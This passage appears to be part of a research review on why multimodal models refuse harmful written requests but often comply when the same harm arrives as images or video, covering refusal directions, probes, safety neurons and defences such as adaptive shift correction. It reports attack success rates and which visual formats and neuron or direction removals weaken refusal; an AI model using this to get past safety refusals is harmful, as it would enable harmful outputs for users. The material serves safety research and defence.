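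This contrast is the most convincing result in the paper because the loophole above cannot produce it. What remains of the subtracted vector is the same for every input, so it would push harmful and harmless requests equally. The difference must come from how later layers respond to each input.

A simple switch would behave this way, such as a unit in a later layer that adds a fixed push towards refusal whenever the evidence of harm exceeds the size of the shift.

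| Input | Evidence of harm | Switch with a shift of 5 | Switch with a shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, answered | 4 | off | on |
| Harmful, refused | 6 | on | on |
| Harmless | 0 | off | off |

Reducing the shift changes only the first row. Guo and colleagues did not look for such a unit, so this is only one way a vector perpendicular to refusal could suppress it.

To tell harmful inputs from harmless ones, the paper sets a threshold on the recovery score for each model, and every threshold is negative. For images with text, the thresholds are −0.34 in Qwen2.5-Omni, −1.70 in MiniCPM-o and −0.56 in Qwen3-Omni, and at least 98.6% of harmless inputs score below them. So at the layers used for this test, the subtraction moves harmless requests away from refusal. A harmful request can count as recovering even if it also moves slightly away from refusal, as long as its score stays above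 the threshold.

### Adaptive shift correction

A fixed correction strong enough to protect against harmful images also harms ordinary use, so Guo and colleagues choose the strength for each input. Their adaptive shift correction, ReGap, measures the recovery score at one layer, then subtracts more of the shift if the score is above the threshold and less if it is below. For images with text, the higher and lower strengths are 0.30 and 0.15 in Qwen2.5-Omni, and 0.10 and 0 in the other two models.

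The table gives attack success on MM-SafetyBench and the image formats of Omni-SafetyBench, and accuracy on MMMU-Pro. Refusal steering adds the text-derived refusal direction to the activations of every input.

| Model and test | Unmodified | Adaptive correction | ShiftDC | Refusal steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, image attacks | 82.1% | 17.1% | 53.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MM-SafetyBench | 76.8% | 14.2% | 46.3% | 1.8% |
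| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, MMMU-Pro accuracy | 25.0% | 25.4% | 25.2% | 9.2% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, image attacks | 86.4% | 30.6% | 70.7% | 6.5% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, MM-SafetyBench | 69.8% | 65.4% | 57.6% | 23.6% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5, MMMU-Pro accuracy | 43.4% | 45.4% | 42.5% | 16.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, image attacks | 83.8% | 48.5% | 54.1% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B, MM-SafetyBench | 58.1% | 36.3% | 26.9% | 21.0% |
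| Qwen3-Omni-30B, MMMU-Pro accuracy | 50.0% | 50.6% | 40.4% | 25.6% |

The adaptive correction beats ShiftDC on image attacks in every model, but only narrowly in Qwen3-Omni, where nearly half of the attacks still succeed. On MM-SafetyBench, ShiftDC does better in two of the three models. Refusal steering usually blocks the most attacks, but the model loses half or more of its accuracy.

The adaptive correction barely changes scores on the ability tests. Across picture, audio and mixed questions, the largest drop is 0.8 points and the largest gain is 2.4, both within the noise for samples of about 500 questions. But these are exam-style questions with nothing that looks dangerous. The paper reports no test of how often the corrected models refuse harmless pictures that resemble harmful ones, such as a man opening his own padlock with bolt cutters. The method also needs two extra partial passes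 through the model. With the correction, Qwen2.5-Omni was 26% slower per request, while Qwen3-Omni was 36% faster, probably because refusals are short.

### MiniCPM-o on MM-SafetyBench

The correction reduced attack success on MiniCPM-o only from 69.8% to 65.4% on MM-SafetyBench, although the same settings cut it from 86.4% to 30.6% on Omni-SafetyBench. On video, attack success on MiniCPM-o fell only from 72.6% to 63.0%.

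Poor detection does not seem to be the cause. Guo and colleagues report that the recovery score picks the right strength for images with text 97.3% of the time in Qwen2.5-Omni, 92.7% in Qwen3-Omni and 100% in MiniCPM-o. The counts of missed inputs in the two Qwen models imply a test set of about 1,930 harmful inputs, three times the 644 requests in their MM-SafetyBench sample, so the test set is probably that benchmark in its three picture styles. If so, MiniCPM-o got the strong correction on every harmful request and still complied with most of them. The correction may have been too weak or slightly misdirected, because MiniCPM-o's strong setting is only a third of the one used for Qwen2.5-Omni and its shift vector comes from a different benchmark.

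The two benchmarks also count success differently. On Omni-SafetyBench, a judge model first decides whether each answer shows that the model understood the request, and the attack success rate covers only the answers that do. On MM-SafetyBench, every answer that isn't a refusal counts as a success, even if it misreads the picture. Some of the remaining 65.4% may therefore be confused answers rather than harmful ones. The paper doesn't directly test either explanation.

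### What the images contain

Guo and colleagues call their image inputs semantically equivalent to the text. This is literally true of images that show the written instruction, as some of theirs do. One example they give the judge model describes an image with "a single line of text" that asks for a list of harmful steps. MM-SafetyBench also uses typed text, along with pictures generated by Stable Diffusion. The reported image results average over several formats, so they do not show how much of the improvement comes from typed words and how much from depicted acts.

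Li and colleagues found that models refuse typed requests more often than harmful pictures, so the mixture matters. Removing the shift might restore refusals of typed requests but not of photographs, and an average over both would hide the difference.

Pairing a written instruction with an illustration of it has a similar weakness, because the shift from text to image also reflects any information the illustration leaves out.

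### Refused and answered, not harmful and harmless

The separability measure uses only harmful inputs and shows how well the refusal direction sorts them by the model's response. A harmfulness probe has to rank harmful inputs above harmless ones, and a direction can do one of these tasks perfectly while failing completely at the other. The numbers below are invented refusal scores for two sets of images.

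| Scores | Refused harmful | Answered harmful | Harmless | Silhouette, refused and answered | AUROC, harmful and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 6, 8 | 1, 3 | 2, 4 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Set B | 6, 8 | 5, 7 | 0, 2 | −0.25 | 1.00 |

In set A, the direction predicts refusal well but does not separate the harmful images that the model answered from harmless ones. In set B, the separability has collapsed, but a probe would detect every harmful image with no false positives. Set B would be expected if the model recognises harm in images but fails to act on it, as Wei and colleagues believe. The falling curves of Guo and colleagues could reflect either a loss of harm information or a loss of its connection to refusal.

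The recovery score distinguishes harmful from harmless inputs with 92.7% to 100% accuracy on images with text, which suggests that the models keep a good deal of information about harm in their activations when the request arrives as an image. But the score measures a response to an intervention, and its shift vector and threshold both come from multimodal data, so its accuracy doesn't measure how well a text-trained probe would do. The harmless inputs also come from OmniInstruct, a separate set of ordinary instructions, which may make the test easier. Balani and Panda's results on text show that harmful prompts can be much easier to distinguish from ordinary harmless prompts than from harmless prompts worded to resemble them.

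### Harmful video with a harmless question

In *V-DEAL*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) directly compare harmful and harmless wording in questions about videos. They gave six models 5,020 harmful videos, sampled at eight frames each, with either an explicitly harmful question or a harmless-sounding question on the same topic. They also asked both questions without the video.

When the question sounded harmless rather than openly harmful, the models gave harmful answers to more of the videos (48.3% on average, up from 35.8%), and refusals fell from 53.1% to 14.2%. The models could mostly identify what the videos showed. On a subset of 300 videos, 90% of their descriptions at least partly matched the reference account of the harmful intent.

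The researchers then computed a refusal direction from responses to XSTest (text) and MM-SafetyBench (images and text). They averaged each input's score over the four layers that best separated refusals from other responses. In all six models, harmful video with a harmless question scored lower on average than harmful text. The models' raw scores are on scales too different to compare, so the table gives the differences in standard deviations, calculated from the means and spreads that Zhang and colleagues report.

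| Model | Harmful video with harmless question, relative to harmful text | Relative to harmless text | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | −2.6 | −1.7 | 59.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −2.1 | −0.4 | 42.7% |
| InternVideo2.5-8B | −1.3 | +0.4 | 36.1% |
| MiniCPM-o-4.5 | −1.2 | +1.3 | 47.8% |
| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | −0.9 | +0.4 | 55.2% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | −0.2 | +1.1 | 49.1% |

The size of the drop varies widely, with harmful and harmless inputs still clearly separated in Qwen2-VL but almost completely overlapping in InternVL3.5. In four models, adding a harmful video to a harmless question raised the score along the refusal direction, though less than harmful words did.

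The harmless text is a poor baseline, however. Without the video, Qwen2-VL refused 91% of the harmless questions, a higher rate than for the harmful ones, presumably because the questions refer to a missing video. Video might also raise or lower the score whatever it shows, and the comparison includes no harmless video to measure that effect. The low scores in the two Qwen models could therefore come from a general shift, a weak harm signal, or both.

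A refusal score that indicates a safe refusal for text does not necessarily do so for video. InternVL3.5's average refusal score was 30.2 for harmful videos paired with harmful questions and 3.7 for the same questions as text alone, yet attacks succeeded 35.7% of the time with the video and 9.0% without it. Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they sorted inputs by score within each condition. Models usually refused harmful text with a middling or high score, but at the same relative position, many still produced harmful answers to harmful video with a harmless question.

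Zhang and colleagues also tried to fix this with a prompt that told the model to summarise the visual evidence and consider it before deciding whether to answer. Average attack success on harmful videos with harmless questions fell from 48.3% to 0.8%, without any change to the model's weights. This supports the view that the models can recognise the harm. It is less clear that they can distinguish harmful from harmless content, because the test used only harmful videos. Five of the six models refused between 72% and 99% of them, but a prompt that made models refuse nearly every video, harmful or not, would score just as well.

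### Words move the score more than pictures

The *V-DEAL* comparison changes both the question and whether the video is present. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the same unsafe image and intent and changes only the wording of the question. In Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 3 12B, the openly harmful wording moved activations clearly further along a refusal axis than the innocent wording did, while the two versions stayed close together on an axis for meaning unrelated to refusal. This result is read from a two-dimensional plot at one middle layer. Because both versions included the image, its presence cannot explain the difference.

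*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) also found that late-layer activations in Qwen3-VL-32B aligned most strongly with a refusal direction for harmful text and moderately for harmful images. Together with the video results, this makes it fairly well established across model families that visual harm produces a weaker refusal signal. As with the padlock photograph, though, a low refusal score does not show that the model failed to detect the harm.

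### How well a text-trained probe ranks images

The direct test would be to train a harmfulness probe on text, freeze it, and measure its AUROC on harmful and harmless images. There appears to be no published result of this kind. Most of the evidence consists of refusal rates and projections onto a refusal direction, neither of which measures how often a probe would rank a harmful image above a harmless one.

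*V-DEAL* has the nearest equivalent test. Zhang and colleagues fixed their refusal direction and its layers in advance, then applied both unchanged to responses to video. The direction separated refusals from all other responses with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.96, and refusals from harmful answers with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.94. It transferred well, but not from text alone, because image-and-text examples helped to set it. It also predicts the model's behaviour rather than whether the input is harmful. Random directions can score well on such a test too. On the easier task, the top 5% of them reached an AUROC of at least 0.75 to 0.83, depending on the model. For MiniCPM-V, which refused very few videos, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.76 to almost 1.

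D'Incà and colleagues used a direction from text alone to compare harmful with harmless images. But they measured the difference in average cosine similarity, which recentring can raise without changing how the images rank.

For the text-trained probe of Zou and colleagues, the separations estimated earlier from its error rates correspond to AUROCs of about 0.96 on text and 0.79 on pictures. At 0.79, the probe would rank a harmful picture below a harmless one about a fifth of the time, and changing the threshold would not fix this. These estimates are uncertain because the error rates are approximate and the experiment used two older models, each with a 7-billion-parameter language model.

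When Zou and colleagues trained their probe on images instead of text, its accuracy on images rose only from about 60% to about 65%. Either they had too few examples to find a direction for harm in images, or harm in images does not lie along any single direction.

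## Visual harm spread over many directions

Harmful photographs may have far less in common than harmful written requests, most of which name a harmful act and ask for help with it. A burglary, a drug laboratory and a street fight look very different, and a model could recognise each from different visual features without combining them into one signal for harm. In that case, a probe that reads a single direction would miss many harmful photographs, even after recentring removed the shift that all images share.

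Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and each of k kinds of harmful image moves the activation by 4 along its own direction, at right angles to the others. A linear probe uses only one direction. The best one weights all k kinds equally, so each kind scores only 4/√k above harmless images. A classifier that sums the squared activations along all k directions does better when k is large, although it also picks up noise from every direction.

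| Kinds of harm | Separation along the best single direction | AUROC, single direction | AUROC, squared scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

A text-trained probe can at most match the single-direction figures, and only if its direction happens to lean equally towards every kind of harm.

Li and colleagues argue that vision-language models handle harm in roughly this way. In the ten models they studied, safety on text depends on a few neurons and directions, while safety on images is "diffuse". Their evidence again comes from refusals, not probe scores.

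### Refusals with and without a harmful image

The table gives refusal rates (%) for the most informative of the 24 combinations of image condition and question in the factorial benchmark. The neutral question asks the model to list the steps of the activity in the image.

| Model | Harmful question, no image | Harmful question, harmful scene | Harmless question, ordinary photo | Harmless question, harmful scene | Harmless question, rendered text | Neutral question, harmful scene |
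|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7 | 76.9 | 18.4 | 18.6 | 32.1 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6 | 95.6 | 37.1 | 41.6 | 59.9 | 56.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0 | 98.1 | 17.7 | 25.4 | 42.9 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8 | 96.8 | 8.8 | 24.8 | 54.5 | 88.7 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3 | 91.5 | 7.3 | 5.5 | 19.4 | 57.8 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9 | 87.4 | 7.1 | 8.4 | 18.3 | 55.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6 | 98.1 | 10.8 | 17.5 | 10.6 | 93.4 |
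| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5 | 97.5 | 10.8 | 17.5 | 10.8 | 50.8 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5 | 99.5 | 19.2 | 17.4 | 32.1 | 89.1 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2 | 67.8 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 11.7 | 10.4 |

When the question is harmful, adding a harmful scene changes the refusal rate by less than 4 points in six of the ten models. Qwen3-VL-2B refuses more often with any image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B refuses less often, and in about half of the cases where it switches to complying, it mentions the image first. Images affect refusals far less in these models than in LLaVA-1.5-7B, where adding a blank picture eliminated more than half of the refusals. But Li and colleagues started from 1,873 intents and kept only those that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text. The benchmark therefore leaves out borderline requests, where an image might matter more.

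When the question is harmless, nine models refuse less than 26% of the time with harmful scenes, and eight refuse more often with harmful text rendered as an image than with the scenes. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the safety mechanism responds to the text and not the image. The low refusal rates don't show this, because answering may be the right response, as with the question about the capital of Peru. Some of the refusals also aren't about harm. Gemma-4-31B and InternVL3.5-8B refused slightly more often with ordinary photographs than with harmful ones, perhaps because the photograph had nothing to do with the question.

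The neutral question is a better test because its wording is fixed, so only the image can make the request harmful. Nine of the ten models refused between 50% and 93% of the harmful scenes, so they do respond to harm in pictures. It is hard to tell how much of this is general caution, because the paper gives no refusal rate for ordinary photographs with the neutral question.

Qwen3.5-9B refused 93.4% of these scenes, but its "thinking" version, which reasons before it answers, refused only 50.8%. On rendered text the two versions were much closer, at 100% and 93.9%. This may be because a photograph is easier to interpret as innocent, and the model can find such an interpretation if it reasons for long enough.

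### Safety neurons for text and for images

In this study, a neuron is a single number inside a layer's attention or feed-forward part, taken at the last prompt token. Each model has around a million. To find those that cause refusal, Li and colleagues first trained linear probes on harmful prompts the model refused and harmless ones it answered, and kept the roughly 2,000 neurons that stood out most. They then replaced each neuron's value, one at a time, with its average over harmless prompts, and measured how much this lowered the probability that the answer would start with a refusal word. They counted a neuron as a safety neuron if its average effect over 250 harmful prompts clearly exceeded that of 300 control neurons.

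Other neurons can compensate when one stops working, so the search was repeated twice with the confirmed neurons fixed at their average values on harmless inputs. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. A single round would have found only 38–78% of the total, depending on the model.

The text search used 900 harmful and 900 harmless prompts. The image search used 2,417 harmful and 2,417 ordinary images, each paired with the neutral question, and covered one more type of neuron than the text search. The last three columns show how many points the refusal rate changed when the researchers fixed all the neurons of one kind at their harmless averages. For harmful questions, the figure is an average over the eight image conditions.

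| Model | Construction | Text neurons | Visual neurons | Harmful question, text neurons fixed | Neutral question and harmful scene, text neurons fixed | Neutral question and harmful scene, visual neurons fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | adapted | 105 | 1 | −72.0 | −24.5 | +6.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | adapted | 48 | 4 | −87.0 | −26.3 | +24.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | adapted | 92 | 3 | −11.1 | −14.5 | +7.0 |
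| Qwen3-VL-32B | adapted | 73 | 1 | −27.0 | −25.6 | +5.6 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | adapted | 82 | 5 | −43.1 | −13.6 | −2.1 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | adapted | 77 | 9 | −48.9 | −24.3 | −6.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | native | 100 | 9 | −8.0 | −32.7 | +1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | native | 130 | 8 | −40.0 | −9.2 | +5.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | native | 123 | 0 | −26.7 | −26.4 | – |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | native | 51 | 0 | −65.0 | +0.2 | – |

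In nine of the ten models, fixing the text neurons also reduced refusals of harmful scenes, so these refusals must depend partly on neurons that matter for text. Most of the refusals remained, however. Gemma-4-31B, for example, still refused about 63% of the harmful scenes, so it must have other mechanisms for refusal that the search did not find.

Some of the text neurons seem to control the wording of a refusal more than the decision to refuse. In Qwen3.5-9B, fixing them removed stock phrases such as "I cannot" from many answers to harmful text, but GPT-4o judged that most of those answers were still refusals. The drop in judged refusals was 9% of the drop in stock phrases.

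The few visual neurons had large effects on new images from the same collection. Fixing the one visual neuron in Qwen2.5-VL-7B cut refusals of such images by 40 points, but on average did not change refusals on the factorial benchmark, whose images come from other sources. Across the eight models with visual neurons, the average change on the benchmark was at most 6.3 points, and in three models refusals rose slightly or not at all. Li and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond to visual patterns that recur in the search images. One dataset, BeaverTails-V, supplied 82.5% of the harmful images, which makes such patterns more likely.

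A low count of visual neurons also doesn't prove that the signal is spread out. The test compares each candidate with control neurons. If random changes disturb refusals of images more than refusals of text, as they did in the experiments on directions below, a visual neuron needs a larger effect to pass. GLM's count of zero is uninformative because the model refused only 5.7% of the harmful images used in the search. Gemma's zero is stronger evidence, since it refused over 90% of them.

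The four natively multimodal models show the same asymmetry as the adapted ones, so adding a vision encoder to a finished language model cannot be the whole cause. Without GLM, however, this evidence comes from only three models in two families. A shortage of harmful images in safety training would explain the results for both kinds of model.

### Removing directions one by one

Li and colleagues then looked for the directions at one layer that best separate harmful from harmless inputs, and removed k of them from the activation:

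h′ = h − [(h · v₁)v₁ + … + (h · vₖ)vₖ]

Here v₁ to vₖ are the directions, each of length 1. If visual harm occupies many directions, refusals of images should keep falling as k grows. As a control, they also removed k random directions, but only in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The table gives the change in that model's refusal rate in percentage points, with refusals detected by stock phrases.

| Directions removed | Text | Text, random directions | Images | Images, random directions | Images, difference from random |
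|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 | −25 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 | −22 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −40 | −13 | −27 |
| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 | −28 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 | −27 |

Li and colleagues conclude that five directions capture safety on text, while safety on images needs at least 50. The random-direction control undermines the claim about images. Removing one direction lowers image refusals by 25 points more than removing a random direction does, and removing 50 lowers them by 28 points more than removing 50 random ones. Nearly all of the additional drop between 1 and 50 directions therefore also occurs with random directions. Li and colleagues report that the difference grows from 22 to 28 points, but they start at five directions, where it is smallest.

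The text half of the claim has a different problem, because removing five directions lowers refusal by only 5 points and removing 100 lowers it by only 7. An effect that levels off at such a small drop shows that these directions matter little to refusal in this model, not that they contain most of what refusal depends on. Arditi and colleagues suppressed refusal by removing a single direction, but they removed it at every layer. When directions are removed at only one layer, later layers may rebuild the refusal from what remains. GLM's results fit the claim better, since removing five text directions cut its refusals by 48 points and removing 50 cut them by 52.

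When the number of directions increased from five to 50, the effect on images grew from 7 to 42 points, from 4 to 19 and from 13 to 22 in the three Qwen3-VL models. Without a random control, we can't tell how much of this is related to safety. All four models with a visual result are adapted models from the Qwen family, so the test provides no evidence about natively multimodal models.

It is also unclear what the extra directions represent. The averages of two groups differ along only one direction, so a method that returns 50 must also use how the activations vary within each group. Photographs vary in many ways, such as lighting, setting and number of people, and harmful photographs may vary in different ways from ordinary ones. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate safety from general visual complexity. Repeating the analysis on a distinction unrelated to safety, such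 as indoor and outdoor scenes, would help. If that also needed 50 directions, the number would reflect how photographs vary in general rather than harm.

Refusal in text also involves more than one direction. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, the directions for the 11 kinds of refusal typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another, and some pairs were close to orthogonal.

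### Evidence for a more concentrated signal

Other studies find that refusals of images depend on fewer directions. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) computed a refusal vector for each of six kinds of input in a multimodal version of AdvBench and compared it with the vector for text. For single modalities, the cosine was 0.89–0.97 and the length was 85–101% of the text vector's. For combinations of modalities, the cosine fell to 0.73–0.86 and the length to 45–72%. Multiplying the cosine by the relative length gives how much signal a text direction would still pick up, relative to text, which is about a third to three fifths for the combinations.

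In that study, the signal mainly shrinks and changes direction only moderately. This agrees with the aligned refusal directions of Guo and colleagues, but the harm signal could still be spread over many directions. A refusal vector is a difference between averages, so it is always a single direction, and individual kinds of visual harm could lie mostly outside it.

Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *SafeNexus*, found neurons that matter for harmful image requests. For each kind of input, they ranked neurons by average activity and by the size of their contribution to the activation. They took the top 3% in each layer for harmful requests and dropped those that also ranked in the top 3% for ordinary ones. Switching off the image-related neurons raised attack success on requests combining text and images from 29.7% to 59.1% in a Qwen model and from 33.7% to 51.4% in another model, VITA. Switching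 off the same number of random neurons gave 33.6% and 32.8%. Switching off only the subset shared with text and audio produced most of the effect, with attack success of 52.1% and 50.5%.

This doesn't directly contradict the neuron counts, because Yu and colleagues selected far more neurons than the roughly 0.01% that passed the stricter test. Their requests also include text, so the shared neurons may be important partly because of the words.

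*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) avoids that problem by using VLSBench, a benchmark whose text alone does not reveal the harm. In PaliGemma 2, removing any one of the best learned features (patterns that a separate training procedure extracts from the activations) cut attack success by 17–28%, with almost no change on ordinary picture questions. But removing a feature cut attack success by 9.67% on average across all 1,061 candidates, so much of the effect may come from disturbing the model in almost any of these places. These features also promote unsafe answers, and a model may store what makes it comply and what makes it refuse in different ways.

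*Diagnosing and Repairing Unsafe Channels in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests a defence with separate safety subspaces for text and images. Leaving out the visual subspace raised attack success in Qwen2.5-VL from 4.6% to 46.1% on one set of image attacks, which suggests that the text subspace alone misses some of the information needed to defend against image attacks. However, these attacks use pixel changes optimised to break the model, which need not resemble pictures of harmful acts.

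### Probes trained on images or on both

If image harm lies along a single direction of its own, training on images would largely solve the problem, and one probe could even detect harm in both text and images. For example, if text harm has a signal of 4 along one direction and image harm has a signal of 4 along a perpendicular one, a probe along the direction halfway between them gets a separation of 2.83 and an AUROC of 0.98 on each. But if each kind of visual harm has its own direction, a linear probe loses accuracy with every kind it has to cover, and a probe trained on some kinds would do no better than chance on the others.

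The similarity between a concept's text and image directions seems to depend on the concept and the model. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) compared the two directions in models that produce both text and images. In one model, their cosine ranged from 0.14 to 0.60 for five of eight concepts, far above the ±0.03 expected of random directions, and was around zero for the other three. In another, Emu3.5, it was near zero for every concept except colour.

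Probes trained on images with questions often do well when trained and tested on the same benchmark. The roughly 65% accuracy that Zou and colleagues found in two older models is at the low end. *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes on the outputs of individual attention heads, using MM-SafetyBench, and the probes for over half of the heads were more than 80% accurate. *Compositional Unalignment* studied a model fine-tuned to refuse requests that are harmful only when the image and question are combined, and found single directions that detected such harm with an AUROC of up to 0.99. Random directions reached about 0.68, which shows that these small test sets can be easy to separate.

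Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025), in *OMNIGUARD*, trained a small classifier with two hidden layers, which can combine several directions in a way that a linear probe cannot. They chose the layer without using harm labels, by comparing images with captions:

layer score = mean cosine of images with their own captions − mean cosine of images with other captions

The score peaked at layer 22 of Molmo-7B's 28 layers. The classifier uses that layer's activations, averaged over all tokens, and was trained on 3,024 harmful image–question pairs and 517 harmless ones. It flagged an average of 95.4% of harmful inputs across six benchmarks, including 92% on VLSBench. It also caught all the harmful text in rotated and mirrored images, but only 0.4% when the text was in base64, an encoding that turns words into apparently random letters.

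These detection rates cover only harmful inputs, and with so few harmless training examples the classifier may also flag many harmless photographs. The base64 result shows that it doesn't flag everything, but testing on text that the model probably can't read is a weak substitute for testing on ordinary pictures.

Probe accuracy tends to fall when the test images come from a different dataset than the training images. When Zhang, Qiu and colleagues trained probes on images from one benchmark and tested them on another, the probes ranked harmful images above harmless ones barely more often than chance. *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern for detectors other than activation probes. Training on labelled image-caption pairs substantially improved detection of the same kind of harm, but the improvement carried over poorly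 to other kinds.

Training on text and images together is much less well studied, and no published work seems to compare text-only, image-only and mixed probes on the same images. The closest comparison is in *SGM* (2025), which tested an intervention on neurons in LLaVA-1.5-7B. The intervention reduced the rate of harmful answers on MM-SafetyBench to 0.06 whether it was fitted on text alone or on images with text. However, the text-only version often cut answers short and reduced the model's general ability much more.

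*Security Tensors as a Cross-Modal Bridge* (2025) compared the activations of pairs of inputs in Llama-3.2-11B-Vision by cosine similarity. For text, a harmless input resembled another harmless input more than a harmful one, starting around layer 9 and most clearly near layer 20. For images with text, the two similarities did not diverge between layers 9 and 20. This doesn't show that a probe would fail, because cosine similarity compares whole vectors and can miss a signal along a few directions that a trained probe could still find.

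One could test directly whether visual harm has a common direction by training a probe on all but one kind of harmful photograph and testing it on the kind left out. If photographs of burglary, drugs and violence share a direction, a probe trained without burglary photographs should still score the man with bolt cutters higher than a man opening his own shed. The harmless images would have to come from the same sources as the harmful ones, or the probe could succeed by detecting which dataset an image came from.

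## The layers that trigger refusal and the layers where image meaning arrives

According to the timing explanation, a harm signal can be large and point in the right direction but reach the last prompt token too late to cause a refusal. It holds that a particular band of layers determines whether the model refuses, and that harmful words have their full meaning by the time they reach this band. An image's meaning becomes text-like only in later layers, so nothing in the band triggers a refusal and the model answers.

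Suppose a trigger starts a refusal when the harm signal at the last prompt token exceeds 3 at layer 16. The invented numbers below show three ways a harmful photograph could fail to activate it.

| Input | Layer 8 | Layer 12 | Layer 16 | Layer 24 | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written request | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | yes |
| Photograph, signal arrives late | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | no |
| Photograph, signal stays weak | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | no |
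| Photograph, signal fades | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | no |

If the signal arrives late, a probe at layer 24 would flag the photograph even though the model answers, and copying the signal back to layer 16 would restore the refusal. If it stays weak, no layer would give a probe a strong enough signal. If it fades, the best layer for a probe comes before the layers that trigger refusal. Only late arrival matches the timing explanation, but much of the evidence for that explanation fits the other two patterns about as well.

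The idea is plausible because Venhoff and colleagues found this kind of delay in factual recall, where LLaVA-1.5-7B identifies what an image shows only after the layers that retrieve facts about it.

### The layers where "sorry" appears

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, were the first of these groups to look for the layers that activate refusal. They collected 20,531 images of guns, knives, alcohol, cigarettes, insulting gestures, blood and pornography, and used a model to caption each one. They then gave three vision-language models either the image or the caption and asked them to describe the harmful content. Their defence rate is the share of answers that a judge model did not find toxic. The models' safety behaviour on text did not carry over to images. For guns, LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B had a defence rate of 51.9%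 on captions, almost the same as its underlying language model (52.5%), but only 2.0% on images. Qwen-VL-Chat had a rate of 86.9% on captions and 5.7% on images.

To find the layers responsible, they used the output matrix to turn the last token's activation at each layer j into word probabilities. They then compared each layer with the one before:

change at layer j for word x = log [P_j(x) / P_{j−1}(x)]

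The activation layer is the first layer at which the probability of an apologetic word, such as "sorry", rises by a larger factor than that of any other word in the vocabulary. If the probability of "sorry" goes from 0.01 to 0.08, its score is log 8, or about 2.1. A rise from one in a billion to eight in a billion gives the same score, so the method can pick out a layer where the model is still very unlikely to apologise. The prompt also told the models to begin with "Sorry but I cannot" if the input was toxic, so the activation layer may partly reflect the models following that instruction.

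The activation layer differed between inputs, so each model has a band of layers from the earliest to the latest. A second experiment supports this band. Xu and colleagues blocked attention to the harmful words in a caption for five layers at a time, and the defence rate fell most when the blocked layers were in the band. Refusal evidently depends on the last token collecting information from harmful words in those layers.

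They averaged the activations of all the image's tokens and of all its caption's tokens, then took the cosine between the two averages at each layer. In the band, this cosine was well below CLIP's score for the same pairs, which they interpret as poor alignment. The comparison means little, because CLIP is trained directly to give matching pairs a high cosine and a language model is not.

They also added the caption's average activation to every image token, again for five layers at a time. This raised the defence rate on images, most when the five layers were in the band, which shows that the band can respond to harm that arrives in text form. But the added vector came from a harmful caption, so the experiment doesn't show whether the image's own meaning arrives later or never becomes text-like.

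### Text-guided alignment

Xu and colleagues then trained a model to bring the two sets of activations together. Their text-guided alignment (TGA) uses the same images as LLaVA, with no safety examples for images. For each training image, it takes a caption written by LLaVA-1.5-13B and retrieves a related text from a collection of about 1.16 million. The model receives the retrieved text, the image and the instruction together. At each layer, let I, C and R be the average activations of the image, the caption and the retrieved text. The added training loss is

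loss at one layer = −cos(I, C) + log[1 + exp(cos(R, C) − cos(I, C))]

The first part rewards an image for resembling its caption, and the second penalises it for resembling the caption less than the retrieved text does. If cos(R, C) is 0.4, an image with a cosine of 0.6 to its caption has a loss of about 0, and one with a cosine of 0.3 has a loss of 0.44. Without the second part, the image might end up as a copy of the text before it.

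The table gives defence rates in per cent. All three columns use the same underlying language model, Mistral-7B.

| Content | Mistral-7B, captions | LLaVA-1.6, images | TGA, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guns | 52.5 | 2.0 | 30.8 |
| Knives | 45.9 | 1.2 | 29.4 |
| Insulting gestures | 43.2 | 0.8 | 22.7 |
| Alcohol | 32.5 | 0.3 | 17.9 |
| Pornography | 27.5 | 1.1 | 20.7 |
| Cigarettes | 22.6 | 0.2 | 17.3 |
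| Blood | 12.3 | 0.6 | 9.5 |

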